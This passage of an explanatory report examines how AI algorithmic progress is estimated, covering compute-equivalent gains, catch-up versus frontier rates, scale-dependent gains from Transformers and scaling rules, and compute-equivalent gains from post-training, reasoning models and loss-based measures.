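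Anson Ho doubts it is a coincidence that such different approaches all estimate software progress at several-fold a year, but the approaches are less independent than they look. The 2025 studies all depend on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and two of them estimate the effect of compute partly from Llama 3.1, so an error in either source would push several rows of the table in the same direction. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his best guess could change from one day to the next.

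The number of years a gain represents depends heavily on which row's rate is used to convert it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 over earlier designs, which they described as nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The same gain would equal about ten months of progress at 10× a year and about eight months at 20×.

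### Why the estimates disagree

Training compute and release dates rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects on model capability. Ho and colleagues estimated software progress at 20× a year when they fitted capability to compute and date together, which implies a k of about 0.12. When they plotted capability against compute alone for every model with a compute estimate, k was 0.22 and software progress at the frontier was 2.7× a year. The plot leaves out dates, so it counts software improvements that arrived alongside more compute as effects of compute. The regression includes dates but has to separate the effects of two quantities that move almost in step, so neither figure is clearly better.

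The differences between developers cause a further problem. The 2024 equation assumes that everyone has equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is false and that it biases the result, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. In the 2024 model, the growth rate of software efficiency for data is a ratio:

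growth rate = β_year / β

Here β_year is how much error falls with each passing year and β is how much it falls with more data. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the algorithms' effect to the data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of software progress is too low. But a developer with much better algorithms might already be leading with a modest dataset and see no reason to scale up. In that case the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of software progress is too high.

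Whitfill suspects that software progress has been overstated. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at 0.04, so the exponential growth rate might be too high by a factor of about nine. Correcting for that would shrink a gain of 2.7× a year to about 1.12×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and Ho and colleagues had already offered another explanation for the low β, that most of their models were of a size that makes competing scaling laws hard to tell apart. Whitfill's simulations show that the bias could be large in either direction. With a true growth rate of 45% a year, the method gave 16.5% when better algorithms went with more data and 93% when they went with less.

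Comparing models within one family, as the 2025 studies did, avoids this bias in k because a single developer trained them all with the same recipe. But the estimate then depends on a few families, and the three Llama generations give different results.

Developers seem to differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared algorithmic improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5× over the period it covers, while the compute that different developers needed for the same capability varied by up to 61×. A reader of Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) pointed out that Gopher, which DeepMind built in 2021, matches two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test called HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of the compute. A trend line from Gopher to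 the later models would show software getting worse.

Lines on a graph are especially sensitive to differences between companies because each line has so few points. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell that much every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. That figure is implausible, and Epoch AI lists it as an outlier. The same distortion is harder to see in other lines that start with one company's model and end with another's, where part of the drop in compute is the difference between the two companies.

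Training aimed at benchmarks also inflates the estimates if it has become more common over time. A model trained for the tests reaches a given score with less compute, and the method counts the reduction as software progress. Even a small effect on the score can matter. With the average k of Ho and colleagues, the possible 0.12-unit advantage on benchmarks that companies publish is equivalent to doubling the compute. If the advantage had grown by that much in a single year, a true gain of 3× would look like 6×. Anson Ho thinks benchmark targeting should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because much of the models' improvement carries over to other tasks.

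### Catch-up and frontier progress

When Scher published the estimate, a commenter objected that it was large because of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If the first model to reach a capability level is inefficient, almost any competent successor will reach it with far less compute, so the drop is weak evidence of new inventions. The commenter wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

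Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The commenter conceded that the two models did not drive the result, but said removing them had noticeably changed the average, probably because of Grok 3. The data also omit many closed models because there are no good estimates of their compute. If the data had included OpenAI's o1, it would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, and the line at that level would have been less steep.

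Scher and the commenter still disagreed about what the number describes, but their forecasts were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about 66 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the lowest-compute model to score 65 would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less. The commenter, using Scher's data, predicted 3 × 10²³, or about 13 times less, but maintained that the falling compute needed for a benchmark score overstates real catch-up progress.

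Scher had defined catch-up progress narrowly, as the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It can be observed because the earlier model and the successors that needed less compute all exist. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models. Measured in compute, it is the forward-looking gain, which nobody observes directly because no developer scales up outdated methods.

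Catch-up progress could easily be faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers know that the capability is achievable and often know roughly how to achieve it. They can also train on the stronger model's outputs, which the first developer to reach the capability can't do. Scher suggested that frontier progress might instead be faster if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there, because a modest algorithmic improvement could then be equivalent to a large increase in compute.

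*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports the first expectation. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000×, but advances at the frontier came mainly from a nearly 5,000× increase in training compute, with modest contributions from shared algorithms. The paper concludes that developers' private know-how helps them more in building smaller, cheaper models with existing capabilities than in staying ahead at the frontier.

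Which of the two rates to use depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers how quickly a dangerous model could become trainable with less compute than regulators monitor, which is a question about catch-up. The paper gives a range of 3× to 60× a year. The low end is the pre-training estimate for 2012 to 2023, and the high end is Scher's weighted average. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years at the low rate and 4.6 × 10²⁰ at the high rate, and few policies would make sense in both cases.

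A catch-up rate of 20× or 60× a year is a poor baseline for judging whether a leading company's software progress has sped up. Progress at the frontier is normally much slower than catch-up, so a company advancing the frontier at its usual pace would appear to have slowed sharply.

### Similar rates for different things

Estimates that agree may not be measuring the same thing. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from three well-known estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve. Epoch AI's estimate is about 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 4× a year in 2025, which is equivalent to halving every 6 months. A study of the price of using models by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found 7½ months. Byrnes argues that these figures agree by accident.

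He thinks the Epoch AI figure mostly reflects a few old innovations that became more valuable as developers scaled up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found this effect in experiments. The Gundlach figure concerns the cost of running models, which he thinks has fallen mainly because developers distill ever-better large models into small ones.

Byrnes objects that Amodei's figure probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips, then buys many more and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then work their way back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5× improvement in algorithms, but multiplying it by the growth in compute counts the same gain twice, because the company has ended up with more chips running at the old efficiency. Byrnes also finds the total implausible, since 4×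 a year over seven years would be about 16,000×. After a reader replied that Amodei had only described the current rate, Byrnes lowered the total he attributes to Amodei to at least 3,000×, which he still finds far too high.

His own estimate for improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data, is less than 10× from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. That is a 600-fold drop, or a halving every nine months, so yet another calculation arrives at the familiar rate. Byrnes suggests that it might break down as follows:

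| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

The factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Still, the example shows how a halving time of nine months can be correct while learning algorithms account for only a 5× gain in seven years. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach got a similarly low rate, about 1.6× a year, from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible with fixed data and model size.

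Some readers thought Byrnes's categories were too narrow. One argued that training models to reason is an efficiency gain like any other, since it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. Another listed more than ten techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments Byrnes relied on had not tested. Anson Ho agrees that better data probably accounts for much of the measured progress, but he is not sure this explanation fits the numbers, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

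Using these figures safely requires checking what each one covers, which recent work does not always do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, notes that a training-side rate and an inference-side rate agree, and pools both to set its baseline. If Byrnes is right, their agreement is not evidence that either rate is correct.

Vladimir Nesov, in an online discussion of effective compute, raised a related objection to multiplying yearly gains together. Suppose a farm grows equal amounts of apples, oranges and pears, then increases its apple harvest tenfold in one year, its orange harvest tenfold the next, and its pear harvest tenfold the year after. It now grows ten times as much fruit, but multiplying the yearly gains would give 1,000 times as much. Nesov thinks much of software progress works this way, because an improvement helps the models and tasks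 of its time but no longer applies to the models that matter a few years later.

Nesov cites a direct comparison in which researchers trained an original transformer and an improved one on the same data. Six years of improvements made training about 5× more compute-efficient, a gain of roughly 30% a year. At 3× a year, the gain would have been more than 700×. A participant in the discussion replied that most of the well-known innovations, including the transformer, still help at larger scales, and that the compute needed to match older models such as GPT-2 had kept falling for about three years. Nesov answered that matching an old model with a small one that uses less compute does not advance the frontier if the skill no longer matters there.

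His objection matters little for a single year's rate, but it weakens any figure that compounds such rates over a long period, such as the 22,000× for 2014 to 2023. Anson Ho gives another example. At his own best guess of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds that hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs.

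## Experiments that test compute-equivalent gains

Researchers can check an estimate such as the 22,000× gain from past software progress by training models with old and new methods on the same data. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the fullest attempt in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they published in November 2025 and have since revised. In small training runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100×, even after adding other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested. They came close to 22,000× only by extrapolating to much larger runs, where a few methods save a larger share of the compute.

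### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues write the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), where C is the compute used to train a model with the old method. The new method needs C ÷ f(C) compute to match that model.

One number describes the improvement only if f(C) is the same for every C. Otherwise, each multiplier holds for only one size of run. For example, a gain of 3 looking backward and 5 looking forward could mean that f(C) is 3 when the old method uses one unit of compute and 5 when it uses five. Anyone who quotes only one of these numbers is choosing a scale, often without saying which.

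The usual estimates from published models assume that better software saves compute equally in small and large runs. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues assumed that better software adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. They noted that it might instead make capability rise faster as compute grows, in which case the saving would depend on the size of the run, but they left measuring this to future work.

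Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted methods by this property to learn whether restricting access to chips would stop AI progress. A compute-independent advance helps about equally at every scale, while a compute-dependent one helps in large runs but does little, or even hurts, in small ones. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at 20× to 50×, using published figures for the compute used to train translation systems. The best English-to-French system of another design took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. A larger transformer matched a combination of older models with about a fiftieth of the compute.

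They also trained small language models at two sizes. Compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Compute-dependent methods did worse than the baseline at the smaller size and about as well as the baseline at the larger one. They considered this consistent with their classification. A commenter on a summary of the work, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, objected that the only compute-dependent method tested was multi-query attention. Developers use it to make finished models cheaper to run, but the experiments measured only how well models predicted text. The objection seems right, so these runs are evidence that some gains are about the same at both sizes, but hardly any evidence that others grow with size.

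The two groups also count gains differently. Sanderson and colleagues include FlashAttention, a faster way to do a calculation that transformers need, among the compute-independent advances. Gundlach and colleagues exclude it because it saves time without reducing the number of operations.

### Removing one component at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading model, and trained it on web text. They measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

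| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A modern optimizer (AdamW) instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Researchers often multiply gains like these to estimate what several changes achieve together. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 versions. The separate gains multiplied to 3.55×, but the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one. They made the same comparison with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one word at a time and was the standard design for language models before the Transformer.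 The product was 21.7×, and the measured gain was 7.9×. At the commonly used rate of 3× a year, 21.7× equals 2.8 years of software progress and 7.9× equals 1.9 years.

Their explanation is that components suit one another. A Ford Model T engine in a modern car would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from smooth curves fitted to many runs. When individual training runs are compared instead, the modern Transformer is 2.7× as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9× as efficient as the LSTM. By that comparison, the four newer components fall only modestly short of the predicted 3.55×, but the shortfall against the LSTM is larger than the fitted curves imply.

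### LSTMs against Transformers

To see whether gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each design. They then fitted the best results of each to a curve:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)

C is again training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant b sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

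Because the exponents differ, the gap between the two designs depends on the amount of compute. Setting the curves equal shows that if a Transformer uses compute T, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39, to match it. The gain therefore grows as T^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

The gap widened within the experiments, from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a harder target. The other two rows below extend the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 and 2023.

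| Where the designs are compared | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Years of software progress at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs, easier target | 7.9× | 1.9 |
| Small runs, harder target | 29× | 3.1 |
| 2017 compute (extrapolated) | 77× | 4.0 |
| 2023 compute (extrapolated) | 352× | 5.3 |

One invention is therefore worth from two to more than five years of progress, depending on the size of the run. The 2023 row also assumes that developers split compute between model size and data by a rule they later abandoned.

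The four newer components did not show this pattern. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. The gain is only approximately constant, because this difference would increase it by roughly 10% for every tenfold increase in compute.

### Balancing model size against data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow about equally, so ten times the compute would roughly triple each.

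Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of switching rules without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law was correct:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data in words or word fragments. For a given compute budget, they used Kaplan's rule to choose N and D, calculated the loss, and then worked out how much compute a developer following Hoffmann's rule would need for the same loss. The gain is the original budget divided by that amount. Their formula gives almost exactly 1× at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.4× at 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴.

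This gain also grows with scale, but for a different reason. Kaplan's rule worked well for runs of about the size his team had tested but wasted more compute as runs grew beyond that, so much of the measured "progress" comes from the growing effect of an old mistake. The calculation shows how much developers could have gained by switching rules, but Gundlach and colleagues don't know which rule the developers of many historical models followed.

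### Rebuilding the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes 352×, and the change in balancing rule contributes 3.7×. The changes whose gains they treat as constant contribute another 2.6×. This includes a 2× gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each word. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023.

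That is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On this scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

If the gain from an existing invention rises with compute, and developers use about four times as much compute every year, measured efficiency will rise steadily even in years when nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for someone limited to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20× in ten years, less than the 32× they attribute to hardware over the same time.

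In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the nonprofit Forethought in August 2026, research fellow James Tillman makes a similar comparison using an earlier version of the paper, which covered 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rises 21,400× if compute grows as it did historically, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155× if compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the Transformer, so progress after its invention would be much slower still.

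These totals depend heavily on extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the largest runs used about five orders of magnitude less compute than the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Since 22,000× lies inside that range, we can't tell from the experiments whether the reconstruction is missing anything. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variant, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total itself.

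Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models behind it. Extrapolating from an LSTM curve fitted to small models could mislead in the same way.

The LSTM might also have done better with different settings. Gundlach and colleagues tried adding a second layer, which made it worse at every size. They also removed dropout, which older recipes used to prevent overfitting, and the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9, so the strongest published recipe was far from the best one for their data. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers. Better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the gap between the two architectures, which accounts for most of the reconstructed gain.

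They ran no experiments on training data either. Loss on one collection of text is a poor way to compare models trained on different collections. They cite a large study in which most historical web datasets were within about 3× of each other in efficiency, but they leave data out of the 3,360× because the estimate is so uncertain. If most software progress comes from better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests it might, experiments that hold the data fixed can't measure most of that progress.

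### The choice of reference method

Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference method can determine whether there is any progress to measure. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts model every year. The recipe never changes, but the compute grows by the usual factor of about four. The dense Transformer, in which all parameters are active for every word, needs twice as much compute to match each of these models, so the gain over it is always 2×. The gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. If it starts at 1,000×, the series looks like this:

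| Year | Gain over dense Transformer | Gain over LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 1,000× |
| 1 | 2× | 1,630× |
| 2 | 2× | 2,660× |
| 3 | 2× | 4,330× |
| Growth per year | 0% | 63% |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 4,330 times the compute to match the year-3 model. But the developer uses one method throughout, so it would be a mistake to read the right-hand column as a 63% annual improvement in its methods.

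The zero in the left-hand column is correct only if the gain from mixture-of-experts models is constant, which is doubtful. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. A commenter on *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argued that many comparisons understate the gain because the two kinds of model need very different amounts of data per active parameter, and researchers rarely tune each separately. If the gain does grow, the left-hand column would also rise without the developer inventing anything, though not necessarily by 63% a year.

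The distortion in years of progress depends on whether the unit covers software alone or software and compute together. Suppose that in a normal year a laboratory quadruples its compute and finds methods twice as efficient, measured against a dense Transformer. The next year, it quadruples its compute again and finds methods four times as efficient. Effective compute grows 8-fold in the normal year and 16-fold in the next. To match these gains, an LSTM's compute would have to grow by those factors raised to the power 1.39, or 18-fold and 47-fold.

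| Reference method | Software growth, normal year | Software growth, next year | Years of software progress | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Transformer | 2× | 4× | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| LSTM | 4.5× | 11.8× | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The software columns divide the growth in effective compute by the fourfold growth in compute. In one year, the laboratory makes 2 years of software progress if the Transformer is the reference and 1.6 if the LSTM is. Overall progress is 1.3 years either way, because changing the reference multiplies the logarithm of every year's growth by 1.39, and that factor cancels in the ratio. The factor cancels only if both designs follow curves of the kind that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. If they do, years of overall progress are a safer unit than years of software progress.

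### Measuring at the new scale or the old one

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development by improving algorithms while the supply of chips barely grows. These forecasts start from the past rate of software progress. If growing compute produced part of that progress, the rate is too high for a period when compute barely grows. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but thinks the error is probably small. All the numbers in his examples are invented.

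In the first example, a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1× as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who measures the gain after developers have scaled up to 10²⁵ FLOP gets 4×, but a laboratory that had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP would have gained only 1.1×.

How much this inflates a company's own figures depends on how the company calculates them. In Davidson's second example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. In 2026, it trains a new one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and improved algorithms. It can measure the improvement in two ways.

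| Scale of the comparison | Compute used by 2026 algorithms | Compute 2025 algorithms would need to match them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scale | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3× |
| Old scale | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5× |

To measure the gain at the new scale, the company uses the 2025 scaling curve to find how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match its 2026 model. Davidson guesses that rumored gains of 10× a year come from this method. To measure the gain at the old scale, the company also has to train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 2025's compute, then compare it with the 2025 curve. This second measurement is the better guide to progress with fixed compute.

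Both results are valid, like current-weighted and base-weighted price indexes, but mixing them creates a false trend. If the company measured an earlier year's progress at the old scale and the latest year's at the new one, a steady pace would look like about 1.3 years of progress in one year (log 3.3 ÷ log 2.5).

Davidson expects the bias to be small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows only a little between measurements, so a new algorithm benefits little from extra scale before the company measures its gain. By the next measurement, the algorithm is part of the reference, so later growth in its advantage doesn't count as new progress. In his example, the new-scale gain is a third larger than the old-scale one. If the company measured four times a year and its improvements arrived evenly, measurements at the two scales would differ by only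 about 7% over the year.

Frequent measurement doesn't correct estimates such as the 22,000× figure, which compare models many years apart. It also can't show which algorithms researchers would have found if compute had stayed fixed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale looks unimpressive in small experiments, so limiting compute could keep researchers from discovering it as well as reduce its benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. Algorithmic progress then looks rapid while compute grows and stops soon after compute stops growing.

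The same paper offers a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Tillman adds that each increase in compute may make new improvements possible, so past rates, even when measured correctly, may poorly predict what researchers could find at today's much larger scale. He thinks this could raise or lower estimates of future progress.

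Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed for his calculations, including the scaling curve of a company's previous algorithms and the performance of its new algorithms at the previous scale. In an earlier Forethought podcast, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and Tillman discussed why such data is held inside the companies and argued for publishing it.

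## Gains from post-training, reasoning and distillation

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers measured how well models predict text, which is what pre-training teaches them. Much recent improvement comes from what developers do afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Researchers can still estimate how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement, but the estimate varies by benchmark.

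### Putting unlike techniques in one currency

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it a calculator or web browser, changing the prompt, generating many answers and picking one, or training it further on special data. Ten points on a math test and ten points on a knowledge test are not the same amount of progress, so the paper converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain.

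They used published results instead of running experiments. In most cases they looked for a result in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the technique's gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20×. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model that had used 7 times as much. On translation it showed no significant gain, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

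Most of the techniques had a gain above 5× and some were above 20×, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. But nearly every technique had a wide spread:

| Technique | A large gain | A small gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20× (facts, math, dates) | 1× (translation) | unchanged |
| Looking up similar text while writing | 43× (Wikipedia text) | about 1× (last word of a passage) | up to 1.1× |
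| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26× (language understanding) | about 2× (everyday physics) | 5× to 50× |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 67× (joining letters) | under 9× (some math tests) | up to 10× |
| Further training on carefully cleaned math and science papers | 1,700× (MATH) | 5× (GSM8K) | unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and ratings | over 3,900× (raters' preferences) | none (many language tests) | unchanged |

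At the usual rate of 3× a year, further training on cleaned papers was worth almost seven years of software progress on the MATH test and a year and a half on GSM8K, another math test. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer, the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million×. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these numbers were implausibly high and attributed this to their assumption that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The 3,900× estimate has a different problem, because the developers trained the model to please raters and then measured how much it pleased them.

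The estimated gains also depend on the baseline models. The largest model in the step-by-step comparison was trained on too little data for its size, which made scaling look less effective than it should have and the technique look better. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with more recent models. They also suspected that researchers tend to publish comparisons with larger models when those comparisons make the new technique look good.

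### Reasoning models and the cost of answering

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9×. Estimates for other tests, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, were between 1× and 100×, with a central value of about 10×. A 10× gain equals roughly two years of software progress at 3× a year, though the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

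Using an S-curve to convert scores into compute exaggerates differences near the maximum score. Suppose ten times the compute triples the odds of a correct answer. Going from 50% to 54% is then equivalent to 1.4 times the compute, while going from 95% to 99% is equivalent to 32 times. Two models close to the maximum score can therefore have very different estimated gains because of a handful of questions.

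The gain also varied by subject. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a practice math competition as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photo was taken, for instance, or at writing fiction. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks.

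The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it omits any extra compute a method uses to produce each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 2 to 3 times as much text per question as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to reasoning training and to longer thinking, so about half of what is counted as better software is extra compute that the developer or the customer pays for when the model is used.

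Whether reasoning is worth the extra compute per answer depends on how many questions people ask. In a hypothetical example, a company has a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer. The company could match a rival by adding reasoning, which would leave training compute about the same but use 20 times as much compute per answer. Or it could train a model with nine times the compute, which would be about three times as large and so use about three times as much compute per answer.

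| | Training | Per answer | Total after 1 billion answers | Total after 1 trillion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add reasoning | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Train a larger model | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

Reasoning has a gain of 9× in both columns. It saves compute up to about 47 billion answers, and after that it uses more than it saves. Davidson and colleagues made the same distinction for policy. The compute needed to answer matters little for judging whether a model can do something dangerous even once, but it does matter for estimating the effects of wide use.

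More computing when a model answers can make up for much less computing in training. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, generated many candidate programs for each problem and submitted the most promising. Its smallest version, given a million attempts per problem, beat a version that had used 100 times as much training compute but had only a thousand attempts. These problems came with tests for filtering out bad attempts, and the tradeoff may differ for essays or legal advice.

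Measuring progress by price instead of training compute at least includes the cost of running the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score has fallen 5× to 10× a year at the frontier, although much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware, so they can't replace a measure of software progress.

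### Progress that pretraining loss leaves out

Some developers measure effective compute by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss can also be expressed as "perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. He also proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could monitor their models better.

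In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index. o1's gain over GPT-4o is about 1× by loss, compared with 9× by GPQA. Loss and the index can also rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

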